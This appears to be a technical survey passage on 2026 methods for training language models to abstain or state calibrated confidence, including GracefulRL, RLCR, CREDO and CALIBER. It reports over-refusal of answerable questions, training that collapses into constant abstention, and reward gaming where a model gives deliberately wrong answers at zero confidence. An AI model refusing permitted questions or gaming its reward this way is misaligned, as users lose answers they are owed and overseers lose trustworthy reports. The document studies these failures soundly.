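Several methods from 2026 vary the reward for abstaining by question. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) bases it on whether the question has an answer. On an unanswerable question, the model gets 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. On an answerable question, it gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for "I don't know".

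This reward penalises a model for abstaining on a solvable problem. A model that detects a possible error in its answer of 456 still earns more reward by submitting it. The method therefore teaches a model to detect missing information, but it also strengthens the incentive to guess on hard but answerable problems.

Training a model to decline works well when questions lack necessary information. After supervised training and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B abstained on 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and explained 55% of them correctly, up from 1%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserved the model's ability, but the same training without unanswerable questions raised accuracy to 67.5%. Most of that difference probably comes from over-refusal, because the model trained to abstain declined 20% of answerable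 questions, compared with 0.5% for the other model. Removing the penalty for declining answerable questions raised the over-refusal rate to 36%.

TIAR instead uses the model's success rate on the current question, p̂, which is the share of right answers among the attempts in a GRPO group. It first computes the usual GRPO scores with TruthRL's rewards, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the score of every abstention. In the group with one right guess and five wrong ones, p̂ is 1/6, so each abstention gains 0.67. If five of the six guesses had been right, each abstention would lose 0.67.

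The adjustment strengthens the incentive but keeps the break-even point at 50%, as in TruthRL's reward, because 1 − 2p̂ changes sign there. The measured benefit is correspondingly small. Pan and colleagues report that TIAR had a better abstention score than TruthRL on 17 of the 31 parts of *AbstentionBench*, about what we would expect by chance, and better accuracy on 11 of 24. They trained each model only once.

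*CalibraRL* adjusts the rewards for both answers and abstentions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, give an answer

±1 − 0.5(k − y)²,

where the first term is +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, k is the average probability of its tokens, and y is 1 or 0 for the outcome. An error with a confidence of 0.9 therefore earns −1.41, and one with a confidence of 0.3 earns −1.05.

CalibraRL uses the attempts in the group to estimate q, the probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%. The reward for abstaining is 0.5(2q − 1). With one right and five wrong attempts, q is 0.94 and the reward is 0.44. If there is only one attempt and it is wrong, q is 0.75 and the reward is 0.25, because one failure is weak evidence. TIAR would add its full adjustment of 1 in that case.

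Zhang and colleagues report that average expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 30.8% across two models and three sets of factual questions. The models could consult documents and gave short answers. Average token probability is likely to be less useful after a long reasoning chain.

### Why training can end in constant abstention

If the reward for abstaining is higher than the model's average reward for answering, training may teach it to abstain on every question. Jha and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward for a right answer at 1 and for a wrong answer at −1. They tested two models on medical questions with four options. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B got 47% right and Qwen3-4B got 68%.

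| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped when the break-even point rose above its accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above all four break-even points, and it kept answering. At the highest reward, Qwen got 48% of the questions right and 10% wrong, so 82% of its answers were right.

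If Granite couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, abstaining on every question would be the best policy at a break-even point of 65%. Always abstaining is a failure of training if the model could have identified some questions it answers reliably, or could have learned to solve more questions with practice.

A short calculation shows why a model may not recover. Use the scale on which a right answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention c. Let a be the probability that the model attempts a problem, and p the probability that an attempt succeeds. The expected reward is

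ap + (1 − a)c = c + a(p − c).

If z is the log-odds of attempting and a is the corresponding probability, the gradient with respect to z is a(1 − a)(p − c). Early in training, p is below c on most problems, so the gradient pushes the model towards abstaining. If a falls to 1%, the factor a(1 − a) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 when the model attempted half the time, so the model would return to attempting only slowly even if p later rose above c.

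Sampling makes this worse. When a is 1%, all eight replies in a GRPO group are abstentions 92% of the time. They all earn the same reward, so the group provides no training signal, and the model gets almost no practice at solving problems.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. As the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the gradient of the expected reward shrinks at least in proportion to the total probability of the other outcomes.

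They demonstrated the collapse in a maze where a small neural network could try to reach a distant goal or go to a nearby safe square. With a reward of 0.1 for the safe square, the network stopped going there. At 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 and above, it quickly learned to go only to the safe square. A bonus for varied behaviour didn't help.

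Qwen3-1.7B also collapsed toward abstaining when it was trained on mathematics with a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, using RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. A 4B model collapsed in the opposite direction when its reward for abstaining was tied to its current success rate. It abstained about 30% of the time at first, but after about 850 steps it had almost stopped abstaining, and about 57% of its answers were wrong.

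A model trained with a high penalty can recover from collapse. In the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles after 80 steps, but on only 10% after 300. The model trained with a penalty of 20 never recovered.

### The GracefulRL objective

GracefulRL replaces the expected reward with

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)),

where P(success) and P(error) are the probabilities that the model solves a given problem or gets it wrong. At c = 0, only success counts. As c approaches 1, avoiding errors becomes all that matters. Because the logarithm of P(success) falls without limit as success becomes rarer, the objective always penalises a policy that has almost stopped succeeding.

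In the example above, the gradient towards attempting approaches 1 − c as a approaches 0. With c = 0.4 and a at 1%, this gradient is about 0.59, whereas the gradient of the expected reward would be at most 0.006, even if every attempt succeeded.

To train a model with this objective, the algorithm samples N replies to each problem and counts the successes, S, and the abstentions, F. Each reply then gets a weight:

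- a right answer gets (1 − c)/S + c/(S + F);
- an abstention gets c/(S + F);
- an error gets 0.

The algorithm subtracts the group's average weight from each reply's weight, then makes replies with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. Here are the results for the group of eight replies at c = 0.4, next to those for the expected reward.

| Reply | Number | Expected reward | GracefulRL |
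|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | +0.775 | +0.608 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | +0.175 | +0.008 |
| Wrong guess | 5 | −0.225 | −0.125 |

With the expected reward, training would make abstention noticeably more likely on this problem. GracefulRL leaves that likelihood almost unchanged, because one correct guess shows that the model can solve the problem. If all six guesses had been wrong, GracefulRL would also have favoured abstaining, at +0.15.

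The successes on one problem share a total weight of 1 − c, however many there are. A single success in 32 attempts therefore gets as much weight as 16 successes would combined. Large weights on rare events make training noisy, so Arora and colleagues add a small constant to S and to S + F in the denominators. This constant, which they set to 1 in the mathematics experiments, reduces the noise, but training no longer follows the objective exactly.

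The guarantee against vanishing gradients applies to the exact gradient, not to an estimate from a limited number of replies. If no sampled reply succeeds, the algorithm has no success to reinforce. In the maze with c = 0.8, training still collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update, and only the run with 64 still succeeded some of the time.

### The best policy under this objective

The logarithms also change which policy is best. For a problem that the model solves with probability p when it attempts it, P(success) is ap and P(error) is a(1 − p). The objective becomes

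(1 − c) log(ap) + c log(1 − a(1 − p)).

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives

(1 − c)/a = c(1 − p)/(1 − a(1 − p)),

which simplifies to a = (1 − c)/(1 − p). This is at least 1 when p is at least c, so the model should then always attempt the problem. Otherwise it should attempt it with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). Under Chow's rule, it would never attempt a problem with p below c. The table compares the two at c = 0.8.

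| Success when attempted | Attempts under Chow's rule | Attempts under GracefulRL | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 22% | 2% | 20% |

The last two columns are for GracefulRL. Whenever p is below c, the error rate is exactly 1 − c, which is 20% here, so the best policy keeps errors on each problem at or below that rate. In this sense, c is a limit on errors rather than a confidence threshold.

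The occasional attempts at hard problems are useful in training because they give the model a chance to discover a solution, but they can lose points when the model is in use. At c = 0.8, the equivalent penalty for an error is 4 points, so the policy loses an average of 0.78 points on each problem in the last row, while abstaining would lose nothing.

This calculation assumes that every attempt at a problem is equally likely to succeed. In practice, a model may notice that one chain is going better than another and answer only on the better one. The objective still favours answering at a lower confidence than Chow's rule does. Suppose that at c = 0.8 a model gets a problem right in 20% of runs, gets it wrong in 10% and abstains in the rest. Answering in one more run improves the objective if the answer has more than a 47% chance of being right, whereas Chow's rule requires 80%.

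### How well GracefulRL works

Arora and colleagues trained one model on about 17,000 mathematics problems to follow five levels of caution (c), each expressed in a sentence at the end of the prompt. For c = 0, the sentence was an instruction to always attempt an answer. For c = 0.8, it was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the more cautious instruction lowered the 4B model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by 3.1 percentage points. If the model never abstained at c = 0, its success rate fell from 20.9% to 17.8%, and it abstained on 73.3% of problems under the more cautious instruction.

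| Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always attempt (c = 0) | 20.9% | 79.1% | 0% | 20.9% |
| Avoid guessing (c = 0.8) | 17.8% | 8.9% | 73.3% | 66.7% |

The model's abstentions were well placed, since abstaining at random on 73.3% of the problems would have left only 5.6% right and 21.1% wrong. But at a penalty of 4, which corresponds to c = 0.8, the cautious model would still lose 18 points per 100 problems, which is worse than never answering. It does better than never answering only if the penalty for an error is less than 2 points. This fits the objective's tendency to favor attempts at problems where Chow's rule calls for abstaining.

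The model also responded to its instruction far more than the Reinforced Hesitation model that was told the penalty. The new objective may explain this, but AIME is also much harder than MATH, which leaves more room for abstention. Stating the level of caution in words instead of numbers may also have helped.

The reasoning chains often give a reason for declining. In one problem about drawing marbles, the model's algebra required two whole numbers to have a product of 5/3, so it recognised that it had probably made a mistake and abstained. An error such as getting 334 instead of 333 may not cause a contradiction like this. In another case, the model doubted that it could finish "within the time allowed", although the prompt set no time limit.

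Arora and colleagues also compared GracefulRL with a model trained to state its confidence. They used an external threshold to withhold that model's low-confidence answers, varied the threshold, and measured success and error rates on four sets of mathematics problems. At both the 1.7B and 4B model sizes, GracefulRL got more problems right at the same error rate.

Post-hoc calibration couldn't have closed this gap, because varying the threshold already uses all the information in the ranking of the scores. But the comparison model was weak in other ways. The 4B version's accuracy peaked after about 400 steps and then fell while its Brier score kept improving. The 1.7B version ended up using only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in training. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the result doesn't show that learning to abstain is inherently better than thresholding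 a good confidence score.

Some of the caution carried over from mathematics to other subjects. On a sample of 8,220 questions from *AbstentionBench*, the 4B model's average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. F1 combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 0.590.

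These scores look less impressive next to that of a model that always abstains. About 45% of the sampled questions were unanswerable, so abstaining on every question would give an F1 of 0.62 on the whole sample. This comparison is only approximate, because the published scores are averages over 20 datasets with different proportions of unanswerable questions. The benchmark also counts declining an answerable question as a mistake, even when the model would have got it wrong, and GracefulRL trains the model to decline in such cases.

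The remaining test was Minesweeper, where the model repeatedly had to decide whether to take another risk. Each board had 36 cells and six mines. Opening every safe cell counted as a success, and hitting a mine or making an invalid move counted as an error. Running out of turns counted as a fallback, the equivalent of abstaining. The table shows results on 500 new boards.

| Training | Success | Error | Fallback |
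|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for fallback (c = 0) | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| RLOO, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At c = 0.5, GracefulRL produced fewer errors and more successes than training without a reward for fallback. Without that reward, errors became much more common near the end of a game, when a risky move was the only way left to earn anything.

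The choice of boards probably contributed to the increase in success. Arora and colleagues used only boards that a player could solve without guessing, so hitting a mine was always avoidable and a more cautious player could win more games. On a board that required a guess, caution would reduce successes as well as errors. They also appear to have done only one training run for each setting.

The language models in these experiments had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and their replies could be at most 4,096 tokens long. Reasoning models often write chains many times longer. Arora and colleagues didn't test agentic coding or other long tasks because of the computing they require. Fallback is also harder to define for coding agents. An agent that has already changed a database has to restore the earlier state instead of just writing "I don't know", and the training needs a reliable way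 to check that it did.

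## Training a model to state its confidence

A developer can also train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, and release the answer only if that confidence meets a threshold set outside the model. Each user can then choose a threshold based on how heavily they penalize errors, without retraining the model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), from 2025. It makes stated confidence much more accurate on the kind of question used in training, but improves it less on other kinds. At least five methods from 2026 try to fix RLCR's weaknesses, although not all of their papers test whether more accurate confidence leads to better abstention.

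### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added one term to the RLVR reward. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)².

The second term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score. In the counting problem, the reward for answering 456 is now −0.90 at 95% confidence and −0.04 at 20% confidence. Wu and colleagues' reward, averaged over all thresholds, has the same formula.

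Suppose the answer is right with probability p. The expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. Its average reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09.

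The correctness term is essential. Without it, a model that correctly reports a 30% chance that its answer is right would receive an average reward of −0.21, while a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would receive 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its Brier score became perfect.

A logarithmic penalty has a similar problem even with the correctness term, because an answer with an honestly stated confidence of 30% would earn −0.31 on average. In a guessing task with five options, a model trained with this penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while a model trained with the Brier penalty got 34.4% right. On real questions, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty didn't fall into this pattern, although it was slightly less accurate than the Brier model.

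RLCR weakens the incentive to solve hard problems. At a stated confidence of q, the reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one. If the model reports 5%, the difference is 0.1, compared with 1 under RLVR. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which would largely offset this, but Damani and colleagues left that step out.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with paragraphs to read. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, to expose the model to different degrees of uncertainty. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. They compared these models with ones trained by ordinary RLVR. In one version of the comparison, they also trained a second 7B model, the classifier, to predict whether each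 answer was right.

In each cell, the first number is for the kind of question used in training and the second is an average over unfamiliar sets.

| Training questions | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR and classifier | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.07, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1%, 56.2% | 0.03, 0.21 | 0.69, 0.68 |
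| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9%, 52.5% | 0.26, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.52 |
| Mathematics | RLVR and classifier | 72.9%, 52.5% | 0.10, 0.33 | 0.78, 0.55 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7%, 50.9% | 0.10, 0.25 | 0.67, 0.60 |

On familiar questions, post-hoc methods could compete with RLCR. The classifier ranked mathematics answers better than RLCR did. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had a higher AUROC than RLCR, at 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. Platt scaling might have corrected most of that error. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that reported 62% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.235.

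RLCR had a clearer advantage over the classifier on unfamiliar questions, where its ECE was lower and its AUROC was higher. But its confidence still differed from its accuracy by more than 20 points on average, so a 75% threshold would often release answers that the user would rather not see.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from prompting the model to analyze its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, prompting the RLVR model to write this analysis lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to only 0.09.

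The loss in accuracy varies between studies. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It answered 52.1% of mathematics problems correctly with RLCR and 59.5% with RLVR. For Qwen3-8B, the difference was less than one percentage point.

### Why stated confidence stays near 95%

RLCR also worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. One possible reason is that the model rarely states low confidence, so training has few chances to reward it.

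*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before reinforcement learning. Each model gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its replies, and its wrong answers clustered at the same high confidence values as its right ones.

Training does little to encourage a response the model rarely gives, as in the collapse into constant abstention. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model reports 0.95 in 99% of its replies and 0.50 in the rest. Reporting 0.50 would earn about 0.20 more than reporting 0.95, but the gradient towards it is only 0.002.

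As a remedy, the same paper proposes CalibSFT, which adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each reply then gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a question with a 30% success rate, the target is 0.65 for right answers and 0.15 for wrong ones. The fine-tuning set includes equal numbers of replies for each target value, because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence from every reply but the reasoning only from correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes.

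Adding this stage before RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight sets of mathematics problems and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight other sets. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on the mathematics sets and from 0.694 to 0.713 on the others. The stage also improved both measures for four other reinforcement-learning methods.

Clustering evidently limits RLCR but doesn't stop it from helping. In the paper, AUROC didn't rise during one RLCR training run, but RLCR without CalibSFT still had a higher AUROC on the mathematics tests (0.824) than the untrained model (0.719).

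### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

The written number is also random. A model may write 0.9 in one reply and 0.5 in another with the same chain and answer. If t is the target, q̄ the average report and v its variance, the expected squared error is

(q̄ − t)² + v.

If the model writes 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, its average report is 0.7. When 0.7 is the right value, its reports still have an expected squared error of 0.04. Because the reported number is sampled, training also can't directly compute how a small change in the model's parameters would change it, so the model has to learn from the rewards for the numbers it samples.

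*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a method called CREDO. It reserves two tokens, H and L, and defines confidence as the probability of H divided by the combined probability of H and L. This number can take any value between 0 and 1 and is always the same for a given chain and answer. Training can adjust it directly by reducing its squared error, while reinforcement learning continues to reward correct answers. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome differs sharply from the model's confidence, such as confident errors.

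In one run with Qwen3-8B on seven sets of mathematics problems, CREDO's AUROC was 0.933, while RLCR's averaged 0.831 over three runs. CREDO was also more accurate, at 75% compared with 68%, partly because of the extra weight on surprising outcomes. Without that weight, its accuracy was 72%.

Fan and colleagues used a simpler method that requires no retraining. They averaged the confidence numbers a model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one it wrote. On mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR and from 0.775 to 0.864 for a model trained only on correctness. Ordinary training may therefore preserve more information about errors than is visible in the written number. The correctness-only model still had an ECE of 0.192, but post-hoc calibration can reduce this kind of error.

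CREDO's training target can pull a model's stated confidence away from the chance that its answer is right. Like CalibSFT, CREDO combines the answer's outcome with the question's success rate, but it does so throughout training. Suppose the model solves a question 30% of the time, but the reasoning in one reply shows that its answer has a 90% chance of being right. With equal weights and eight replies per question, the best confidence under CREDO's target is 64%. A 75% threshold would then withhold the answer, even though its chance of being right is higher than that. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the target doesn't guarantee calibration, but they use it because it makes training less noisy.

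### Before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence before reasoning and confidence afterward need different targets. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves such a question, whereas afterward it can judge the answer it has written. If six of eight replies to the counting problem give the correct answer, 457, and two give 456, the target before reasoning should be 0.75 for all eight. The target after reasoning should be 1 for the six correct replies and 0 for the other two.

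CALIBER trains a model to give both confidence estimates. It rewards each estimate for being close to its own target, along with the usual reward for a right answer. Training with all these rewards at once failed because the early estimate collapsed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained only the early estimate for the first 400 of the 500 training steps with a 7B model.

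On a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers, the 7B model's final confidence had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.059 for the best method in which the model states only one confidence number. Accuracy was 78.0%, about 1 percentage point below RLVR's. Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose each method's best checkpoint, so these ECEs are probably somewhat too low. For a 30B model, the advantage over RLCR almost disappeared on mathematics (0.022 against 0.029) but was large on GPQA (0.025 against 0.130).

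Swapping the two targets tests the argument. On mathematics, the 7B model had a slightly lower ECE with the targets swapped. On the three unfamiliar sets, both models had a lower ECE with the intended targets. Matching each number to its target therefore seems to matter mainly on unfamiliar questions.

### Separate scores for the reasoning and the answer

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and a reward based only on the answer encourages high confidence in it. Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, asks for a confidence in the reasoning, r, as well as one in the answer, q. It subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

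- λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is right;
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong.

A right answer gets the highest reward when the model is confident in both the answer and the reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, this method had an AUROC of 0.83 on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 0.76 for RLCR, and almost the same ECE. On six other sets, its ECE was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for RLCR.

The penalty also changes which answer confidence is best. If both weights equal λ, the expected reward is highest when

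q = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)),

which is below p whenever the outcome is uncertain. At p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the model should report 0.4. RL-ARC therefore loses RLCR's guarantee that the true probability is the best report. This downward bias may explain part of its lower ECE on unfamiliar questions, where models trained with RLCR tend to be overconfident. It is a less likely explanation for the improved ranking on mathematics.

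The reward doesn't check the reasoning, so after a lucky guess, training moves r towards q even if the reasoning was nonsense. The separate score can help only if the model can already distinguish unsound chains from sound ones to some extent.

### Confidence during the chain

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCM, a method that trains confidence at several points along the chain. At each point, the model answers several times, and a small network learns to use the model's hidden states to predict the share of those answers that are right.

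The model's reward is its usual reward for correctness plus a margin. The margin is the network's average confidence at points where at least half the answers were right, minus its average confidence at the other points. Suppose few answers are right at the first two points because of an early mistake, and most are right at the next two after a correction. If the network's confidences are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the margin is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. The margin rewards the model for hidden states that make the two kinds of points easier to tell apart.

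Wang and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024 and 2025, RLCM had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods that train for calibration. RLCR was badly overconfident on AIME 2024, scoring 0.243 on ECE restricted to groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. A model trained only on correctness scored 0.108 when a network similar to RLCM's estimated confidence from its hidden states. Some of RLCM's advantage over RLCR may therefore come from using hidden states instead of a written number, rather than from the margin.

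### Using the number to abstain

Better calibration doesn't guarantee better abstention. One method in Finlay and colleagues' comparison trains a model to state its confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics, the 30B model trained this way had an excellent ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, meaning its confidence separated correct from incorrect answers barely better than chance.

CREDO's tests measure abstention most directly. Fan and colleagues kept only the most confident 50% or 80% of each model's answers and measured how many of those were right. They also counted how many different thresholds a user could choose from.

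| Questions | Training | Right among top 50% | Right among top 80% | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 92.7% | 91.5% | 21 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 95.2% | 91.0% | 15 |
| Mathematics | CREDO | 98.6% | 96.2% | 372 |
| Code | Correctness only | 79.7% | 65.2% | 17 |
| Code | RLCR | 80.9% | 60.8% | 12 |
| Code | CREDO | 88.5% | 68.6% | 932 |

CREDO would score about 50 points per 100 mathematics problems and RLCR about 8, at 80% coverage and with a penalty of 9 points per error. Some of CREDO's lead comes from solving more problems, because the score depends on accuracy as well as ranking. RLCR's lower accuracy also explains why training on correctness alone scored slightly higher than RLCR at this coverage.

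The evidence for the other methods is less direct. The CalibSFT paper reports that its improved confidence estimates also help a system decide which answers to release. Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to set a cut-off that keeps errors near a target, and Wang and colleagues report that using RLCM's confidence made it more efficient. Lee and Lee's measures include the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all levels of coverage. Finlay and colleagues evaluated CALIBER on calibration, ranking and accuracy, but did not test abstention.

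Damani and colleagues used RLCR's confidence to choose among several answers, but not to decide when to abstain. They also tested a model trained on a ternary reward, which had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. Because they instructed that model never to abstain during the test, the comparison measures its confidence but not its learned ability to abstain. When Arora and colleagues let their model abstain, GracefulRL did better than withholding answers whose stated confidence fell below a threshold.

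### Does the number only reflect how hard a question looks?

A model could meet much of this training's objective without evaluating its own answers. It might learn that 30% confidence is usually right for competition problems and 90% for school arithmetic, then report those numbers regardless of its reasoning on a particular problem.

A model that judges only how hard a question is could still score well on ECE and AUROC. Suppose it solves 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, gets equal numbers of each, and reports exactly those probabilities. Its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC 0.81, about the same as CALIBER's 0.806 for the 7B model on mathematics. Yet it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The counting problem looks easy, so the model would report 90% confidence in both 456 and 457.

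This kind of confidence is still useful for abstention. At a penalty of 3, the model would correctly answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. It would fail on questions that look easier than they are, and the cues it learned could be misleading in a new subject.

Damani and colleagues offer some evidence that the confidence a model states after RLCR training depends on more than the question. They sampled 16 chains for each question and found that confidence varied more across these chains than when they kept the chain and answer fixed and varied only the analysis. This shows that the reasoning affects the stated confidence, but not whether the effect is in the right direction.

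Their voting experiment is more convincing. They sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote, averaged over seven sets of questions. If confidence depended only on the question, all votes on a question would have the same weight and the result wouldn't change. So RLCR's confidence must contain some information about which answer to a given question is right.

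CALIBER makes it possible to see how reasoning changes a model's confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points during reasoning when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but too small to move many answers across a threshold. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the early estimate may pick up cues such as subject, format and difficulty, and that this may help calibration on new questions, but they haven't tested this directly.

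Other results suggest that RLCR doesn't even track difficulty well. In the CalibSFT experiments, accuracy after RLCR was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. CalibSFT brought average confidence much closer to accuracy across sets of questions, raising the correlation on mathematics from 0.77 to 0.96, though a model that judged only difficulty would also have a high correlation.

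RLCM's design addresses the objection most directly because its margin compares points within a single chain, where the question stays the same. When a chain has both good and bad points, a confidence based only on the question would produce a margin of zero. A clearer test of any of these methods would compute AUROC separately for each question, using right and wrong answers to that question.

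## Whether trained refusals follow what the model knows

A refusal, like a stated confidence, may reflect only how hard a question looks. A model could learn to decline questions about obscure subjects, or to write "I don't know" whenever the prompt mentions a penalty, without using any information about its chance of being right.

Three kinds of evidence would suggest that a model's refusals reflect self-knowledge. First, the model should mostly decline questions it would get wrong, and its refusals should match its own record of right and wrong answers better than another model's. Second, it should decline more often when wrong answers are penalized more heavily. Third, its decision should stay the same if someone rewords the request without changing the question or the stakes. A model that declines every question about minor historical figures might do well on the first test, because it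 would get most of them wrong, but it would fail the second if it declined them just as often when wrong answers carried no penalty.

### A stated threshold and the words "I abstain"

Moon tested open models in all three ways. The main group had 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three training stages of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. These models answered short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The prompt stated Kalai and colleagues' proposed rule that the model should abstain if its probability of being correct is below t. One version added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

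The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 of these questions. In each cell, the first number is without the extra line and the second is with it.

| Model | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 4%, 54% | 24%, 93% | 20%, 91% | 19%, 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B (final) | 12%, 58% | 80%, 97% | 70%, 97% | 68%, 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10%, 53% | 53%, 88% | 54%, 89% | 59%, 92% |
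| Phi-4 (14B) | 6%, 18% | 17%, 38% | 16%, 40% | 14%, 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 is equivalent to raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 9, but with the line, it lowered mean abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered mean abstention by 5.5 percentage points, so the models answered slightly more often when the penalty was higher.

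Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-4's abstention rate had plenty of room and rose by only 3 points.

A model can abstain at a constant rate and still be following the threshold. If it thinks nearly all its answers are more likely wrong than right, it should decline them at every threshold from 0.5 up. The final OLMo 3 would have to believe this about 483 of the 500 questions. When told to answer everything, it got 32% of those 483 right, so the belief would be reasonable on average but far too pessimistic about some questions.

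The results without the extra line are harder to excuse. If a model's estimate of its chances is fixed, it cannot justify declining a question at a threshold of 0.5 and answering it at 0.9. Across five thresholds, models made inconsistent decisions of this kind on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the final OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Some of this may be instability rather than a failure to understand the rule. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions at the same threshold, OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45 of them.

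The prompt's wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, mean abstention was 24% when the prompt expressed the rule as points lost for errors, and 10% when it told the model to answer only if more than 75% sure. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%. Allowing the model to say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, raised it to 55%.

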